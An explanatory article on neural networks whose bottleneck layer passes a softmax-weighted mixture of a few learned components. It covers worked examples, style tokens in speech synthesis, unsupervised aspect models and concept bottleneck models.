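# Neural networks that represent things as weighted mixtures of a few inspectable vectors

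## How a mixture bottleneck works and how one component is inspected

A mixture bottleneck is a layer in a neural network that passes on only a weighted average of a fixed set of vectors. These vectors are its components, which papers also call basis vectors, tokens, prototypes or codes. Only the weights, which are positive and sum to one, change with the input. Unlike an ordinary network, a network with this layer has a list of components to inspect. The list often has no more than a few dozen entries, so a person can go through all of it, putting all the weight on one component at a time, running the rest of the network, and looking at the output.

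### Why the numbers inside a network are hard to read

A network computes its output in steps, or layers. Between layers, the network's internal representation of the input is a vector, a list of numbers that can have several thousand entries in a language model. Each entry is a coordinate, and researchers often call the unit that computes it a neuron.

Most coordinates do not stand for one thing, such as the presence of a face or the grammatical number of a noun. In the image classifier ResNet50, one neuron responds strongly to pictures of lipstick and of wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. This is usually called polysemanticity. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues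 (2026) give a strict definition in which two distinct concepts must each drive the neuron to a high value, and changing that value must alter the model's behaviour on both.

Part of the explanation is linear algebra. Suppose a layer produces a vector h and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix M. If we rotate h by R and replace M with MR⁻¹, the product stays the same, because (MR⁻¹)(Rh) = Mh. The network gives identical outputs with different coordinates, so good performance alone gives no reason to expect one set of coordinates over another. A concept may therefore lie along a direction that combines hundreds of coordinates. Rotation does change the result where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, such as setting negative values to zero. The individual axes then become special, and Barez and colleagues call this exception a privileged basis.

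In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that individual neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, a result that *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* places at the start of the modern discussion. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested how well single coordinates in one language model match those in another, before and after a random rotation. Across 12 models, the average correlation was 0.27 before the rotation and 0.25 after it. The drop was small but appeared in all 12 comparisons, and similar drops appeared when the target was a linguistic feature such as well-formed syntax. In every model, the best rotation they found did far better than the original coordinates. So single coordinates are a little more meaningful than arbitrary directions, but still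 far from easy to interpret.

Those measurements come from a part of the model where no function is applied to each coordinate separately. Neurons look better in the parts where one is. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that neurons there give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a trained model's activity as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary.

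At one point in the network, a mixture bottleneck gives the reader K weights to inspect, each attached to a vector the reader can test. It does not make the coordinates any more readable.

### The construction

Cut the network in two at the chosen point. The part before the cut is the encoder and the part after it is the decoder. For a given input the encoder computes K scores, a₁ to a_K, one for each component. The scores can be any real numbers. The softmax function then turns them into weights:

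w_k = exp(a_k / T) / [exp(a₁ / T) + … + exp(a_K / T)]

or, for short, w = softmax(a/T). The positive number T is the temperature. Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, spell out why the formula (with T = 1) yields proper weights: exponentials are never negative, and dividing each by their total makes the results sum to one. The layer's output is the mixture

z = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w_Kb_K

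where b₁ to b_K are the components. The decoder receives z and nothing else.

Suppose a model has three components in two dimensions, b₁ = (1, 0), b₂ = (0, 1) and b₃ = (1, 1), and its encoder produces the scores (2, 1, 0) at temperature 1. The exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The first coordinate of the mixture is 0.665 + 0.090 = 0.755 and the second is 0.245 + 0.090 = 0.335. The decoder produces its answer from these two coordinates alone.

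The components are trained parameters, like the numbers in the encoder and decoder. Gradient descent trains all three together by repeatedly shifting every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is on the task.

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, the gradient for component b_k is w_k g, so each component moves in proportion to its weight. In the example, the gradient is 0.665g for b₁ and only 0.090g for b₃. The gradient for the score a_k is (w_k / T) g · (b_k − z), so training raises a score when moving the mixture towards that component would reduce the loss. Both gradients contain the factor w_k, so a component with almost no weight on an input learns almost nothing from it.

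Some designs build the mixture differently. In *The Polytopal Neural Network* (Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues, 2026), the encoder first produces an ordinary vector, and the layer replaces it with the nearest mixture of K corner vectors. Each corner is a mixture of encoded data points, and a person can look up the training images closest to it. The next layer still receives only a mixture whose weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the rest of the account also applies here.

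### Testing one component

The single-component test keeps the trained network's parameters fixed and replaces the mixture weights computed by the encoder with a one-hot vector, which has a one for component k and zeros everywhere else. This makes the mixture exactly b_k. The test then runs the decoder on this mixture and records the output.

For the second component in the example, the weights become (0, 1, 0), so z = (0, 1), and the decoder's output from that z is the result for the component. The test doesn't use the encoder, so it needs no input, and K runs of the decoder cover all the components. In *Style Tokens*, Wang, Stanton and colleagues (2018) did this with a speech synthesiser by conditioning it on one learned style vector at a time. In *Hierarchical Global Style Tokens*, a practical guide to a later version of that layer, Baas (2022) suggests setting the weights by hand after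 training to get a sense of what each vector encodes.

The test is hardly necessary if the decoder is a single linear step. The output for any mixture is then the K single-component outputs averaged with the same weights as the mixture, and one can read each component's contribution from the parameters. Wedenborg and colleagues note that with a nonlinear decoder, the weights describe the intermediate representation, and one has to follow their effect through the later computation.

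The test also assumes that there is no bypass, meaning another route by which information about the input reaches the output. Real systems often have one. *Tessellating The Earth* (Cher, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns a latitude and longitude into a vector useful for predicting climate, land cover and similar properties. The model uses almost exactly the formula above, with 64 learned tokens as components. But the final vector is an equal blend of the token mixture and a second vector that the model computes from the coordinates without using the tokens. Setting the weights to one-hot would control only the token mixture, and even if every token had a clear meaning, the tokens would not explain the other half of the blend.

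### The simplex and the temperature

The weights are K non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the set of all possible weights is called the simplex. It is a line segment for two components, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. Its corners are the one-hot vectors. In the triangle, one weight is zero along each edge, all three are positive in the interior, and each is one third at the centre.

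Each point of the simplex gives one mixture, and together the mixtures fill the convex hull of the components, which is the region with the components as its corners. Even extreme scores can't move z outside it. In the example, the two coordinates of z add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃, which equals 1 + w₃, so their sum always lies between 1 and 2. The mixture can't reach (0, 0) or (3, −1), whereas an ordinary layer has no such limits. The restriction is much tighter at realistic sizes. Wang and colleagues used ten components of 256 coordinates each, and ten points span at most nine dimensions, so the mixture can vary in at most nine of the space's 256 dimensions.

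The temperature decides whereabouts in the simplex the weights tend to fall. The ratio of two weights is exp((a_i − a_j)/T), so halving T squares the ratio. For the scores (2, 1, 0) and the same three components:

| Temperature | Weights | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | (0.693, 0.494) |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | (0.755, 0.335) |
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | (0.883, 0.133) |
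| 0.1 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.000000002 | (0.99995, 0.00005) |

A high temperature makes the weights more equal, and a low one concentrates them on one component. Cher and colleagues set T to 0.05 in the part of their model that processes satellite images, which makes the weights nearly one-hot, with one or two tokens strongly active for each image. The drawback, which follows from the gradients above, is that components with small weights receive very little gradient. In the last row of the table, the second component receives 0.00005 of the gradient and the third receives practically none.

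In exact arithmetic, softmax never gives a weight of zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. z therefore stays strictly inside its region when no two components coincide and none lies within the hull of the others. The single-component test places z at a corner that the working network can approach but not reach. Sparsemax can produce exact zeros, and Wedenborg and colleagues found similar reconstruction error on three image datasets when they used it in place of softmax. Hard selection goes further by forcing the weights to be one-hot during normal operation, so the network uses a single component instead of a mixture.

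### Two things with similar names

Attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind current language models, also takes a softmax and forms a weighted average. For each position in a text, an attention head compares a query vector with a key vector from each position it can draw on, divides the scores by the square root of the head's dimension (which acts as a temperature), applies softmax, and averages the value vectors at those positions. The model computes these value vectors afresh from each text, so there is no fixed vector to inspect by putting all the weight on it. The transformer also adds the result to the vector that was already there, so attention is not a bottleneck in the sense used here. A mixture bottleneck can still use the same operations, with the learned components serving as keys and values. Wang and colleagues built theirs this way, and they note that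 its attention learns only how similar the input is to each component, not an alignment.

The "softmax bottleneck" is a limit on what a language model's output layer can express. Yang, Dai and colleagues named it in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). They considered the table of true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each possible next word. The model approximates this table using a hidden vector of d coordinates for each context and another for each word, so its matrix of scores has rank at most d. Kanai and colleagues explain that taking the logarithm of the softmax gives the scores minus a constant for each context, which can raise the rank by at most one. If the true table has rank above d + 1, the model must give wrong probabilities for at least one context.

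Yang and colleagues proposed computing several softmax distributions and averaging the probabilities. They showed that averaging the hidden vectors before a single softmax does not remove the softmax bottleneck. A mixture bottleneck does something close to this second operation. A mixture bottleneck with K fixed components, placed directly before a language model's output layer, would limit the rank of the scores to at most K, so it could worsen the softmax bottleneck but never remove it.

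The term is still in use, but the emphasis has shifted. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that two hidden dimensions are enough to give the most likely next word its correct probability. They find the greater harm in training, where the output layer suppresses 95 to 99% of the gradient's norm as the gradient passes back to the rest of the model.

### What divides people

People agree on the construction but disagree about where the components should come from. They can be learned without labels, taken from a list of concepts named beforehand, or extracted from a network that was trained without the constraint. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a list for its "known" concepts, which its model adds to unknown concepts and a residual. Much of the disagreement is about whether a component does the same thing in a mixture as it does alone,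 and whether a second training run would find the same set. People also disagree about whether accurate predictions are any evidence that the components are real, what is lost by imposing the constraint, and how many components to allow.

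## The case for learning the components without labels

One option is to let training determine the components. On this view, if a network must pass its information about an input through a mixture of a few vectors, and is trained only on its task, vectors that a person can understand will emerge. Nobody needs to write a list of concepts or label any data. This is most attractive where labels are poor. Wang and colleagues note that speaking style has no objective measure, that annotating it is expensive, and that human raters often disagree. A list written in advance also leaves out whatever its writers did not think of.

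### Corners as reference points

Ronak Mehta, a machine-learning researcher, gives a geometric reason to expect this kind of restriction to produce readable parts. If a number in a network can take any real value, a value of 7.3 tells us very little on its own, because there is no largest or smallest value to compare it with and every stretch of the number line looks the same. A number that has to lie between 0 and 1 can be compared with two fixed ends, and 0.97 is close to one of them.

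With several coordinates, the shape of the allowed region matters. Limiting a vector's length gives a ball, and all points on its surface are equivalent. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, which is over a million when n is 20. The region where the absolute values of the coordinates sum to at most one, an octahedron in three dimensions, has only 2n corners, and each corresponds to one coordinate and a sign. Mehta still prefers the simplex because zeros last longer there. In the octahedron, a coordinate at zero can drift to either side. On the simplex, no weight can go below zero, so a weight of zero puts the point on a face, which is a smaller simplex over the remaining components.

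The simplex also rules out most of the rotations that make ordinary coordinates arbitrary, because they would move some sets of weights off the simplex. The only rotations that map the simplex onto itself permute its corners. Training can also easily favour the corners by rewarding a larger sum of squared weights, which is 1 at a corner and 1/K at the centre, where K is the number of weights.

All this makes the corners easy to find, but it gives no reason to expect the vector at a corner to match anything people have a word for, and a second training run might put different vectors there. Most inputs also land inside the simplex. Mehta complains that points inside the octahedron are nearly arbitrary vectors. The same complaint applies to the simplex, though less so when a low temperature keeps the weights near the corners.

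Mehta's plan would keep vectors on the simplex throughout the network, not just at a single bottleneck, with special layers that turn one set of weights into another. Mehta reports that early experiments suggest this is not easy to implement, and that the loss of performance needs more work. Softmax takes more computation than the operations it would replace, and it makes gradients vanish more readily. Applying it repeatedly also pulls the weights away from the corners. At temperature 1, three applications take the corner (1, 0, 0) to (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), then (0.42, 0.29, 0.29), then (0.36, 0.32, 0.32), which is nearly the centre. Moving each vector to the nearest point of the simplex avoids this drift, but it requires sorting the coordinates every time. The systems that have worked mostly avoid these problems by restricting vectors to the simplex at one point in the network.

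### How global style tokens work

The founding example comes from speech synthesis. Wang and colleagues started from Tacotron, a network that turns text into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. A further step converts this into audio. People can read the same sentence aloud in many ways, and a network that sees only the text tends to learn an average of them, which sounds flat over long passages. Wang and colleagues added a bank of ten components, called global style tokens, to represent the information about how a sentence is read that the text leaves out.

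During training, a reference encoder takes in the spectrogram of the recorded sentence. Its six convolutional layers pick out local patterns, and a recurrent layer reads their output in order and summarizes it in 128 numbers. Each of the ten tokens is a vector of 256 numbers that starts out random and passes through tanh, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The text encoder's states have the same size and also pass through tanh, and Wang and colleagues found that applying it to the tokens made them more diverse. An attention module scores each token against the summary, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The network adds the weighted mixture of tokens to the text encoder's state at every position in the sentence, and the rest of Tacotron predicts the spectrogram. The only training signal is the error in that prediction.

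The reference encoder receives the same recording that the network has to reproduce, but the network can't simply copy it because the mixture carries too little information. The text already supplies the words, so the network does best when it uses the mixture for things the text doesn't determine, such as pitch and pace. Baas makes the general point that if a model can get some information more easily elsewhere, it learns to remove that information from the layer's output. The layer is a bottleneck only for the recording, because the decoder also receives the text. A person who inspects the tokens therefore learns nothing about how the network pronounces words.

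A comparison with an earlier system supports this account. That system passed the 128-number summary straight to the text encoder, without tokens. Wang and colleagues used both systems to synthesize a 258-character sentence in the style of three reference recordings, whose texts had 10, 96 and 321 characters. The system without tokens failed on the two shorter references because it compressed the sentence to fit the reference's duration, and even with the longest one some words were hard to make out. The ten-token model handled all three. A model with 256 tokens, more than the 128 numbers in the summary, also handled all three, so a small bank can't fully explain the tokens' robustness.

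The mixture also improved the speech. In a side-by-side test on 60 audiobook sentences, listeners preferred the token model to plain Tacotron by 40.6% to 32.9% with one reference recording and by 45.0% to 33.1% with another. The rest had no preference.

### What single tokens did

To test single tokens, Wang and colleagues trained a model on 147 hours of audiobooks read by one narrator in an animated storytelling style. They then removed the reference encoder and used one token in place of the mixture. In their main comparison, they synthesised two unrelated sentences with three tokens. One token lowered the voice's pitch, another made the pitch fall over the sentence, and the third made the speech faster. The tokens' pitch and loudness curves kept the same relative order in both sentences, so the effects did not depend on the words.

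These tests only approximated single-component tests, because Wang and colleagues first multiplied each token by 0.3. The weights then sum to 0.3, so the result generally lies outside the region that the mixtures fill. They also tried factors of −0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a token for fast speech and a token for animated speech. Larger factors made the speech steadily faster or its pitch more varied. The negative factor made the speech slower or calmer, although the network had seen only positive weights in training. Large factors could make the speech unintelligible.

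Each token therefore behaves more like a control that can be turned up, down or backwards than like a category. This gives someone who wants to steer the voice more control than the construction guarantees. It is weaker support for the claim that the corners of the simplex are the meaningful points, because the tests followed a line through each token and were mostly away from the corner itself. The descriptions also rest on plots of a few tokens and on the researchers' own listening. Wang and colleagues encourage readers to listen to the samples, but they do not count how many of the ten tokens a listener could describe.

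They say that some tokens are mixed. One may represent speaking rate alone, while another combines attributes that occur together in the training data, such as low pitch and slow speech. This follows from the method, because nothing in the loss favours the division that a person would make. If the narrator always slows down when speaking at a low pitch, a single token for both reconstructs the recordings as well as two separate tokens would, and it leaves a token free for something else.

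Baas describes a later design by An and colleagues that stacks several token layers and is meant to sort the attributes. The first layer approximates the encoder's summary, each later layer approximates what the previous layers missed, and the output is the sum of the layers' mixtures. With three layers of five tokens each, the first broadly encoded the speaker's gender and other coarse traits, the second encoded finer features of the speaker's identity, and the third encoded details such as microphone quality and noise. This orders the attributes from coarse to fine but does not ensure that each token represents only one attribute.

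### The noise experiment

Better evidence comes from data in which the researchers knew what there was to find. Wang and colleagues made four training sets from clean recordings of one speaker, using a room simulator to add background noise and echo to 50, 75, 90 or 95% of the recordings. They trained a plain Tacotron and a token model on each set, without labels showing which recordings were noisy.

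When they conditioned the model on one token at a time, some tokens produced music, some echo and some general background noise, while others produced clean speech. They picked a clean token by ear, again scaled it to 0.3, and had listeners rate the naturalness of 100 phrases on a five-point scale, with eight ratings per phrase.

| Recordings with added noise | Plain Tacotron | Model set to a clean token |
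|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.819 | 4.080 |
| 75% | 1.819 | 3.993 |
| 90% | 1.609 | 4.031 |
| 95% | 1.353 | 3.997 |

Plain Tacotron scores 4.0 when all its training data are clean, so the token model lost almost nothing even when only one recording in twenty was clean. This is the study's best result for unlabelled learning, because the components matched a division the researchers had built into the data, and outside listeners confirmed it. The size of the token model's lead over plain Tacotron on noisy data is weaker evidence, because plain Tacotron has no input for leaving out the noise, and a model trained with a noise label might have done as well. A person also had to listen to the tokens and choose one.

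Ten tokens were enough to give a clean token when half the recordings were noisy, but the noisier sets needed 20. With too few tokens, a property can be present in the data and useful for the task but still not get its own component.

### Larger banks, several heads and a lookup table

Wang and colleagues also trained a model with 1,024 tokens on 68 hours of audio from 439 TED talks, which vary in speaker, room and microphone. Plain Tacotron failed to learn from these data. In the token model, different tokens corresponded to different speakers. A linear classifier that used the mixtures picked the right speaker out of 431 in 75.0% of cases, compared with 73.4% for i-vectors, a representation designed for recognising speakers. Because the classifier used whole mixtures, its accuracy doesn't show that any single token had a clear meaning.

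Wang and colleagues also compared labels with tokens, which were shared across all the talks, on the TED data, where most talks are in English and a few are in Spanish. They used the token model to generate speech for 100 English phrases, given a recording of a Spanish speaker, and a second model to do the same given that speaker's label. A speech recogniser's word error rate was 18.68% for the token model and 56.18% for the labelled one. The labelled model probably did worse because the label had only appeared with Spanish text, so the network could associate it with anything about those recordings, including the language.

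In attention with several heads, each head computes its own weights over the tokens, and the layer joins the heads' outputs end to end. This improved style transfer significantly, and by more than adding tokens did, but it made the model harder to inspect than the single-head version, which gave the clearest demonstrations. With ten tokens, four heads produce 40 weights and four separate mixtures, and choosing one token in each head gives 10,000 combinations, compared with ten for a single head.

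The other finding is that early attempts to replace the mixture with a lookup table, which selects a single entry, did not match the mixture's results. Later systems have made discrete codes work. *Voiced-Aware Style Extraction and Style Direction Adjustment for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) describes one that encodes style at several levels as entries from learned codebooks. The codebooks remove information unrelated to style, so less of the reference recording's content leaks into the output.

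### Two earlier models of text

Researchers working on text had already trained mixture bottlenecks without labels. In *Feuding Families and Former Friends*, Iyyer, Guha and colleagues (2016) tried to trace how the relationship between two characters changes over a novel. They collected 380,408 passages from 1,383 works of fiction, each about 200 words long and mentioning exactly two characters. Their model starts with word vectors from an earlier algorithm, which placed words used in similar contexts close together. It averages the word vectors in a passage to get v, combines v with vectors for the book and the two characters, and uses softmax to produce weights over K components. To make relationships change gradually, it blends these weights with those of the previous passage. A blend of two points on the simplex is still on the simplex, so the output r is still a mixture in the sense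 used here.

The model has no further decoder. Training pushes r towards the passage's own vector v and away from the vectors v′ of passages drawn at random. The loss for each random passage is

max(0, 1 − r·v + r·v′)

where the dot measures how far two vectors point the same way. If r·v is 0.9 and r·v′ is 0.2, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once r matches its own passage better than the random one by at least 1. The model thus has to distinguish passages, and need not reproduce v exactly.

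Nothing in this loss prevents two components from being nearly the same, so Iyyer and colleagues add a penalty. They write the components as the rows of a matrix R and penalise the size of

RRᵀ − I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of RRᵀ is the dot product of two components, so the penalty is zero only when every component has length one and is at right angles to all the others. Take the components (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from the earlier example. The first two satisfy the condition together. The third has a dot product of 1 with each of them and a squared length of 2, so RRᵀ − I has five entries equal to 1, and its size (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is about 2.24. No choice of three vectors in a plane can bring it to zero. In a space of 300 dimensions, which Iyyer and colleagues used, 50 components fit easily.

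Because the components lie in the same space as the word vectors, a person can read one by listing the words nearest to it. The words nearest to one component were "regretful", "rueful", "pity", "pained" and "despondent", and an outside annotator labelled it sadness. To measure how readable such lists are, Iyyer and colleagues showed crowd workers a component's top five words plus an intruder from another component, and asked them to find the intruder. Random guessing would be right one time in six. Workers were right 73% of the time on average across models with 10, 30 and 50 components. They were right around 50% of the time for three topic models, which are statistical methods that describe each document as a mixture of word distributions. Some components scored much lower than the average, including one the annotator had labelled worship, for which only one worker in ten found the intruder.

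In another test, workers read a plot summary and chose which of two models had better traced the relationship. They preferred the mixture model to a topic model for 87 of 125 relationships. The workers saw only the label of the component with the largest weight at each point in the story, so the test did not measure whether people can read the full mixture. Iyyer and colleagues chose softmax over other functions because it gave the most interpretable results, since it tends to select a single component.

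In *An Unsupervised Neural Attention Model for Aspect Extraction*, He, Lee and colleagues (2017) used almost the same design to look for the aspects that customers write about in reviews, such as food or service. They kept the form of the loss and the penalty, but rescaled every component to length one before computing the penalty, so that the penalty depends only on the angles between components. They also replaced the plain average of a sentence's words with an attention-weighted average that gives less weight to words that belong to no aspect.

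With 14 components, the model trained on restaurant reviews separated main dishes ("beef", "duck", "pork") from desserts and drinks, while the human labels in the dataset count them all as food. One component was a jumble of "aged", "reward", "white", "maison", "mediocrity" and "principle". Three judges looked at the top 50 words of each component. A majority found 11 of the 14 components coherent for restaurants and 10 of 14 for beer, compared with 8 or 9 coherent components for three topic models.

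Plain clustering did nearly as well. The k-means algorithm, which divides the word vectors into groups and takes the centre of each, gave 11 coherent aspects for restaurants and 9 for beer. These centres were the starting values that He and colleagues used for their components, so training added one coherent aspect in one dataset and none in the other. Training did improve the word lists within the coherent aspects, where the judges accepted more of the top words.

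The gain was clearer when the model assigned sentences to aspects. He et al. report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's assignments that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

| Aspect of restaurant reviews | k-means | Mixture model, plain word average | Mixture model, weighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.755 | 0.791 | 0.828 |
| Staff | 0.659 | 0.693 | 0.757 |
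| Ambience | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.740 |

Half or more of the improvement over clustering comes from the weighting of words, which happens before the bottleneck.

These models show that components can become readable without labels, but much of the readability came from the word vectors, which both groups kept fixed while the components trained. Iyyer and colleagues say that letting the vectors change ruins the interpretability of the components. Text played a similar role in the speech model by supplying the words, which left the tokens to represent style. The claim that restriction and a task are enough is therefore too strong, because something else in each design also limited what the components could come to mean.

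The penalty is still in use. *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026), a robot-control model, applies the same form of the penalty to a small set of bottleneck tokens, on the grounds that a compact set helps only if its members carry different information. For part of training, the model also blocks the direct route from perception to action, so information has to go through the tokens.

### Later measurements of speaking style

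The closest direct measurement of what style-token weights encode comes from Nishihara, Wells and colleagues (2024), in *Low-dimensional Style Token Control for Hyperarticulated Speech Synthesis*. They trained a speech model with ten tokens and four heads on recordings of one Scottish speaker. The speaker read normally in some recordings and as if to a person with a hearing impairment in others, which makes speech slower, higher-pitched and more carefully articulated. They then analyzed the 40 weights with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first direction accounted for 49.4% of the variance and largely separated the two speaking styles. The first four together accounted for about 80%.

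The analysis also showed that the plain recordings fell into two groups that the labels did not distinguish. By listening to them, Nishihara and colleagues confirmed that the speaker had used two styles of plain reading. Supporters of unlabelled learning hope for discoveries like this. However, the readable unit was a direction across 40 weights, and no single token stood for clear speech. To find that direction, Nishihara and colleagues needed recordings of both styles and a second analysis on top of the bottleneck, much as they would have with an ordinary internal vector.

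The direction gave partial control over how carefully spoken the samples sounded. Thirty listeners compared pairs of samples and judged those from the plain end less carefully spoken. They heard no significant differences among the samples from the clear end, perhaps because audio quality fell towards the extreme. A simpler model, with one learned vector for each of the two labels, was not significantly worse in audio quality.

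More recent studies use style tokens without testing them one at a time. *GST-BERT-TTS* (Ogura, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) adds mixtures of style tokens to a language model that predicts the pitch, energy and timing of Japanese speech. On a corpus of 170 speakers, this cut the mean squared error for pitch from 0.773 to 0.266. For speakers outside the training data, the speech was often monotonous, and Ogura and colleagues suggest that the space the tokens span does not represent such speakers well. The study does not establish what each token meant.

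Work on ordinary style vectors, which are not built from a bank of components, gives some idea of what the restriction might add. *Kanade* (2026) applies principal component analysis to vectors that summarise whole recordings, shifts a vector along one direction at a time, and regenerates the speech. The first direction seems to correspond to the speaker's gender, and the second and third are harder to describe. In *HiStyle* (2025), such vectors group first by vocal timbre and then, within each voice, by attributes such as pitch variation. If mixtures follow the same order, a small bank trained on many speakers may use up its components on voices, leaving none for styles. The TED model, whose tokens turned out to correspond to speakers, fits that pattern.

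Tests of whether a representation has separated two things can miss information that remains. This is a caution for Wang and colleagues, who take the low error rate on English phrases as strong evidence that style tokens are free of text content. Whealing, Gaizauskas and Hain (2026), in *Asymmetric Correspondence Learning for Lexical and Style Embeddings*, trained one encoder for words and another for style and tested the style vectors with a linear classifier, the usual check. It identified the speaker 97.9% of the time and the word 0.17% of the time. But when they clustered the same vectors, the clusters matched the words with a score of 0.24, against 0.44 for speakers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The style vectors still contained word information, in a form that the linear classifier could not use. Whealing and colleagues' model has no mixture bottleneck, and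 ten tokens leave less room for hidden information than an ordinary vector does, though forty weights or 1,024 tokens leave more room than ten tokens.

A learned set of discrete parts can also fail to be readable along the dimension that a person cares about. Audio codecs compress sound into sequences of learned codes, and *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) examines whether the codes for one vowel are arranged by pitch. They are not, apart from one small cluster of high-pitched codes in one codec, although pitch was among the clearest attributes in the style tokens. Codecs differ from style tokens in that they choose codes by hard selection and for short stretches of sound, but they too learn a fixed set of vectors from reconstruction.

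Speech synthesis has meanwhile moved towards controls that people can understand from the start. *How Do Instructions Shape Speech?* (2026) studies systems that take a written caption, such as a request for a calm, deep voice, and measures how much attention each word receives over the course of the speech. Attention to the word "loud" has a correlation of 0.64 with the energy of the speech. The paper also uses the phrase "style tokens", but to mean words in the caption, whose meanings people knew before training.

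## The case for naming the components in advance

A component that emerges from training has no guaranteed meaning. Wang and colleagues had to listen to their style tokens to find out what each one did, and some tokens combined several attributes. The alternative is to fix the list of components first, label the training data with it, and train the network so that each component matches its own label. A language model's word vectors already have names, but most networks have no such vectors, so someone has to supply the labels. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that the labels are necessary because a network trained without them will use whatever internal arrangement lowers the loss. With a fixed list, two training runs may produce different parameters, but a person can inspect both networks using the same named components.

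### Concept bottleneck models

The standard design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). The encoder takes an input, such as an X-ray of a knee, and produces one score for each named concept, such as a bone spur or a narrowed joint space. The decoder predicts the answer, here the severity of arthritis, from those scores alone. To turn an ordinary network into one of these models, the designer gives one layer as many units as there are concepts and adds a loss that trains each unit to match its concept label. The training data therefore need concept labels as well as answers, but the trained model needs only the input.

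Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the encoder and decoder. In independent training, the decoder learns from the true concept labels while the encoder learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the decoder then learns from the encoder's predictions. Joint training minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network trained only on the task.

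The knee data had 36,369 examples, each with ten concepts graded by radiologists and a four-level severity grade. The bird data had 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. Because the attribute labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the value that most photographs of that species had for each attribute.

| Training | Knees: root mean squared error | Birds: species wrong |
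|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

Requiring the network to use concepts named in advance did not reduce its accuracy in grading knees, where radiologists use the same concepts to decide the grade. The sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. In identifying birds, the requirement added between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points of error.

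Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the concepts from the ordinary network after training, by fitting a linear predictor for each concept to the network's internal activity. The average error on knee concepts was 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottleneck models, and on bird attributes it was 9% against 3%. These results favour training with the useful concepts if they are known beforehand.

Another experiment suggests that naming the components can make a network rely less on accidental correlations in its data. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the bottleneck models in between 48% and 50%. The background is a poor clue to an attribute such as black wings, because many species share the attribute and it therefore appears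 on many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues warn that other lists of concepts may not give this protection.

### Correcting a concept by hand

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she can correct its score and rerun the decoder. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected randomly chosen groups of related attributes, such as all the wing colours, and needed several groups for a large gain. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a better-informed choice of what to correct can reduce the task error to less than a tenth of the existing method's with the same number of corrections.

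*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether the gain depends on the concepts' meanings. The main test raised the scores of the concepts labeled as present in each image. The control raised the same number of scores but shuffled which concept belonged to which unit. The gain relied on the correct pairing, so raising scores at random would not have produced it.

A correction differs from the single-component test because raising one concept score usually doesn't lower the others. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses a separate detector for each concept, which gives a probability between 0 and 1, so several concepts can be fully on at once. With three concepts, the possible scores fill a cube, while the weights of a three-component mixture fill a triangle. A one-hot vector over the 112 bird attributes would describe a bird with, say, a black wing and no size, shape or beak. No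 training photograph shows such a bird, so the decoder's output would mean little.

A correction changes one concept's score and leaves the others as the encoder set them for that input. It shows how the concept affects the network's answer in that case, not necessarily what causes the disease in a patient. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, the decoder is a single linear layer, so each concept adds its score times a fixed list of 200 numbers, one per species, which a person can read directly. The knee decoder has three layers, so the effect of one concept can depend on the others. Replacing that decoder with a linear layer made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

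### Leakage

All this assumes that a score contains only what its name describes. Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings, and the encoder scores "black wings" at 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both scores round to yes, so both concept predictions are correct. But a decoder can separate the two species by checking whether the score is above 0.94, so the score also contains information about species that its name doesn't describe. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, called leakage, in 2021. Joint training encourages it because the task loss can adjust the scores in any way that helps the decoder.

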